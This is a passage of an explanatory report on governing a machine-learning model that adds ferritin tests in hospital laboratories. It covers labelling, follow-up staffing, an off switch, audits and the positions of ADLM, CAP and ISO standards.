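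Once the test has run, a label can at least prevent confusion about who or what ordered it. It might read: "Ferritin added by software, not requested by your doctor. Reasons: small red cells, falling haemoglobin. The software had no information on symptoms or drugs." The label lengthens the report, and there is little evidence on whether busy doctors would read it. The laboratory information system should store the label, since developers will need it when they train the next version of the software.

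A label doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the result, so each added test also needs a named recipient. This could be the ordering doctor, if she has agreed to receive such results, or a specialist nurse. If the recipient hasn't opened a low result within a week, the LIS could alert a deputy. Following up 15 low results a week at ten minutes per patient takes two and a half hours, not counting further tests or appointments. If the hospital can't spare that time, it should raise the threshold until there are only as many low results as its staff can handle. This would leave some deficient patients undetected, but finding them helps little if nobody contacts them. The follow-up of hepatitis B patients in London suggests that named staff make a large difference, though the programme had no comparison group without such staff.

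Finally, the laboratory needs a switch that turns off the model and brings back fixed rules. Any scientist on duty should be able to use it, for example after a faulty software update or a sudden change in the number of added tests. Turning the model back on should require the committee's agreement. If the model adds an average of 50 tests a week and the number varies only by chance, the standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7, so the weekly number should nearly always be within three standard deviations of the average, or between 29 and 71. This check would not detect a model that kept adding 50 tests a week but for the wrong patients.

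The fixed rule the laboratory falls back on can itself order too many tests. The most sensitive of the simple rules tested in Boston would have added 325 ferritin tests that doctors had not ordered for every 1,000 blood counts. If the hospital's patients were similar, pressing the switch would raise the number of unrequested tests from 50 a week to 325, far more than the staff had planned for. The hospital should therefore choose a narrower rule and test it during the silent run. Having no automatic ferritin testing would also be risky, because doctors who had come to rely on the model might not start ordering the test again at once.

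### What professional bodies ask for

Professional bodies ask for most of the checks on the model, but for few of the ways to refuse a test. ADLM's position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, calls on Congress to extend the federal laboratory rules to AI, which the rules don't explicitly mention. ADLM wants laboratories to monitor models continuously, much as they monitor their analysers. It also asks developers to give laboratories the data and technical access to check a model independently. A hospital should secure that access before it buys, because a supplier has less reason to grant it afterwards. The statement doesn't address whether to tell patients that a model contributed to their care. It also leaves out generative AI, so it offers little help with language-model agents.

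ADLM's policy report goes further in some respects, proposing outside quality checks for AI modelled on the proficiency tests that laboratories already undergo. For instance, an outside body might send the same set of patient records to many hospitals and compare their models' answers. It could also ask clinicians to judge the models' proposals and measure how many wrong ones they catch, though the report does not suggest this.

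ADLM calls for clear roles and responsibilities in both documents, and in the report it insists on human accountability however much a hospital automates. It does not recommend in either document that the ordering clinician be able to refuse an added test. A hospital could follow all 11 of the report's recommendations and still send a GP a ferritin result the GP did not expect. ADLM also has an interest in its main conclusion, that laboratories should have a central role in governing healthcare AI. The argument is convincing for calibration and changes of analyser, where laboratory staff have decades of experience, but less so for the threshold, which depends on what a missed deficiency means for a patient.

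The table in the European checklist has no item on overriding the software either. This is less surprising because Carobene and colleagues wrote the checklist for people who develop and assess models. They cite a survey in which only about a quarter of European laboratories had AI projects under way. Many laboratories have therefore not yet had to decide who may refuse a model's orders.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories against checklists. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, describes a new item, GEN.20315, under which laboratories should identify, control and monitor risks in advance, beginning when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. Introducing a ferritin model would be a good time to do this. But CAP currently uses the item only to collect data, so a laboratory can't lose its accreditation over it. The item also doesn't specify a method.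 A CAP adviser told Newitt that staff discussions such as daily huddles can help to reduce risk, and a laboratory could hold those without inviting any ordering clinicians. GEN.20315 doesn't specifically address who approves reflex tests.

International standards are also general. ISO 15189 sets requirements for quality and competence in medical laboratories. According to EFLM's January 2025 guidance on the standard, the 2022 revision was meant to focus more on patients' interests and safety and to remove unintentionally prescriptive requirements. That suggests laboratories have some freedom in how they meet it.

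A separate standard on AI in medical laboratories, ISO 24051-1, is still in preparation. The British version of the draft, BSI's *BS ISO 24051-1 Medical laboratories* (2026), is dated 20 March, and national standards bodies were voting on the draft in June. ISO says the standard applies to expert systems as well as machine learning, so it could cover iLFT, whose status under the AI Act is uncertain. It contains 13 pages of general principles, so it is unlikely to settle details such as how long a laboratory should hold an added test.

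### Does someone have to review every order?

A laboratory director might object that this checking defeats the purpose. The model is useful because doctors overlook iron deficiency when they are busy, and a message about ferritin reaches them while they are still busy. They may ignore the message, which doesn't help the patient, or click "accept" without reading it, in which case the hospital pays for a review that nobody does.

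The objection is weak for a single test, since reviewing 50 suggestions a week takes only 25 minutes. With 40 such tests, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours a week, and doctors would probably stop reading the suggestions properly. Requiring a signature for each suggestion might then give a hospital less real control than requiring none.

Clinicians can control the rules without reviewing every order. Laboratories already work this way when they add a free T4 test after an abnormal TSH result, and when they use autoverification, in which a computer releases results that meet preset criteria without anyone looking at them. The College of American Pathologists' *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Updates* (2021) lists autoverification among its laboratory checklist topics, so accreditors already deal with decisions that laboratories make by rule.

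*From automation to agentic artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, by Gruson, Gouget and colleagues (2025), is an opinion from a division of the international federation of laboratory medicine. They similarly expect laboratory professionals to supervise AI agents and handle exceptions, with audit logs to show what the software did. They hold the supervising professional responsible for the outcome, which is fair only if that person can stop the software.

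Gruson and colleagues' main example of better test ordering is a fixed rule. A health region in Saskatoon, Canada, cut unnecessary thyroid hormone tests by 40% to 60% by reinforcing a reflex algorithm. They suggest that an agent could enforce such algorithms across several computer systems. Clinicians would keep the control they already have if the agent only carried out the approved rule, but if it decided when the rule applied, its decisions would need the same silent run and approval as the ferritin model.

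The comparison with autoverification is also incomplete, because autoverification releases the results of tests that a doctor ordered, whereas the ferritin model initiates new tests. Clinicians can't foresee which patients a trained model will pick, so their approval gives them little control without regular audits.

If two clinicians each spend five minutes on 100 added tests every quarter, the audit takes about 17 hours, compared with about 217 hours for reviewing every order from all 40 tests. But a random sample of 100 would include only two or three orders for each test, and could easily miss a serious problem with one of them. The reviewers should therefore look mainly at tests whose numbers have changed or whose results have the most serious consequences, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.

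The committee should also decide in advance what an audit can change. Suppose it approved the ferritin rule expecting a third of the added tests to be unnecessary, and the reviewers find that half were. It could raise the threshold, return the system to suggesting tests instead of ordering them, or switch the model off. If it has agreed on none of these beforehand, the laboratory will probably keep adding the tests while the committee discusses the report.
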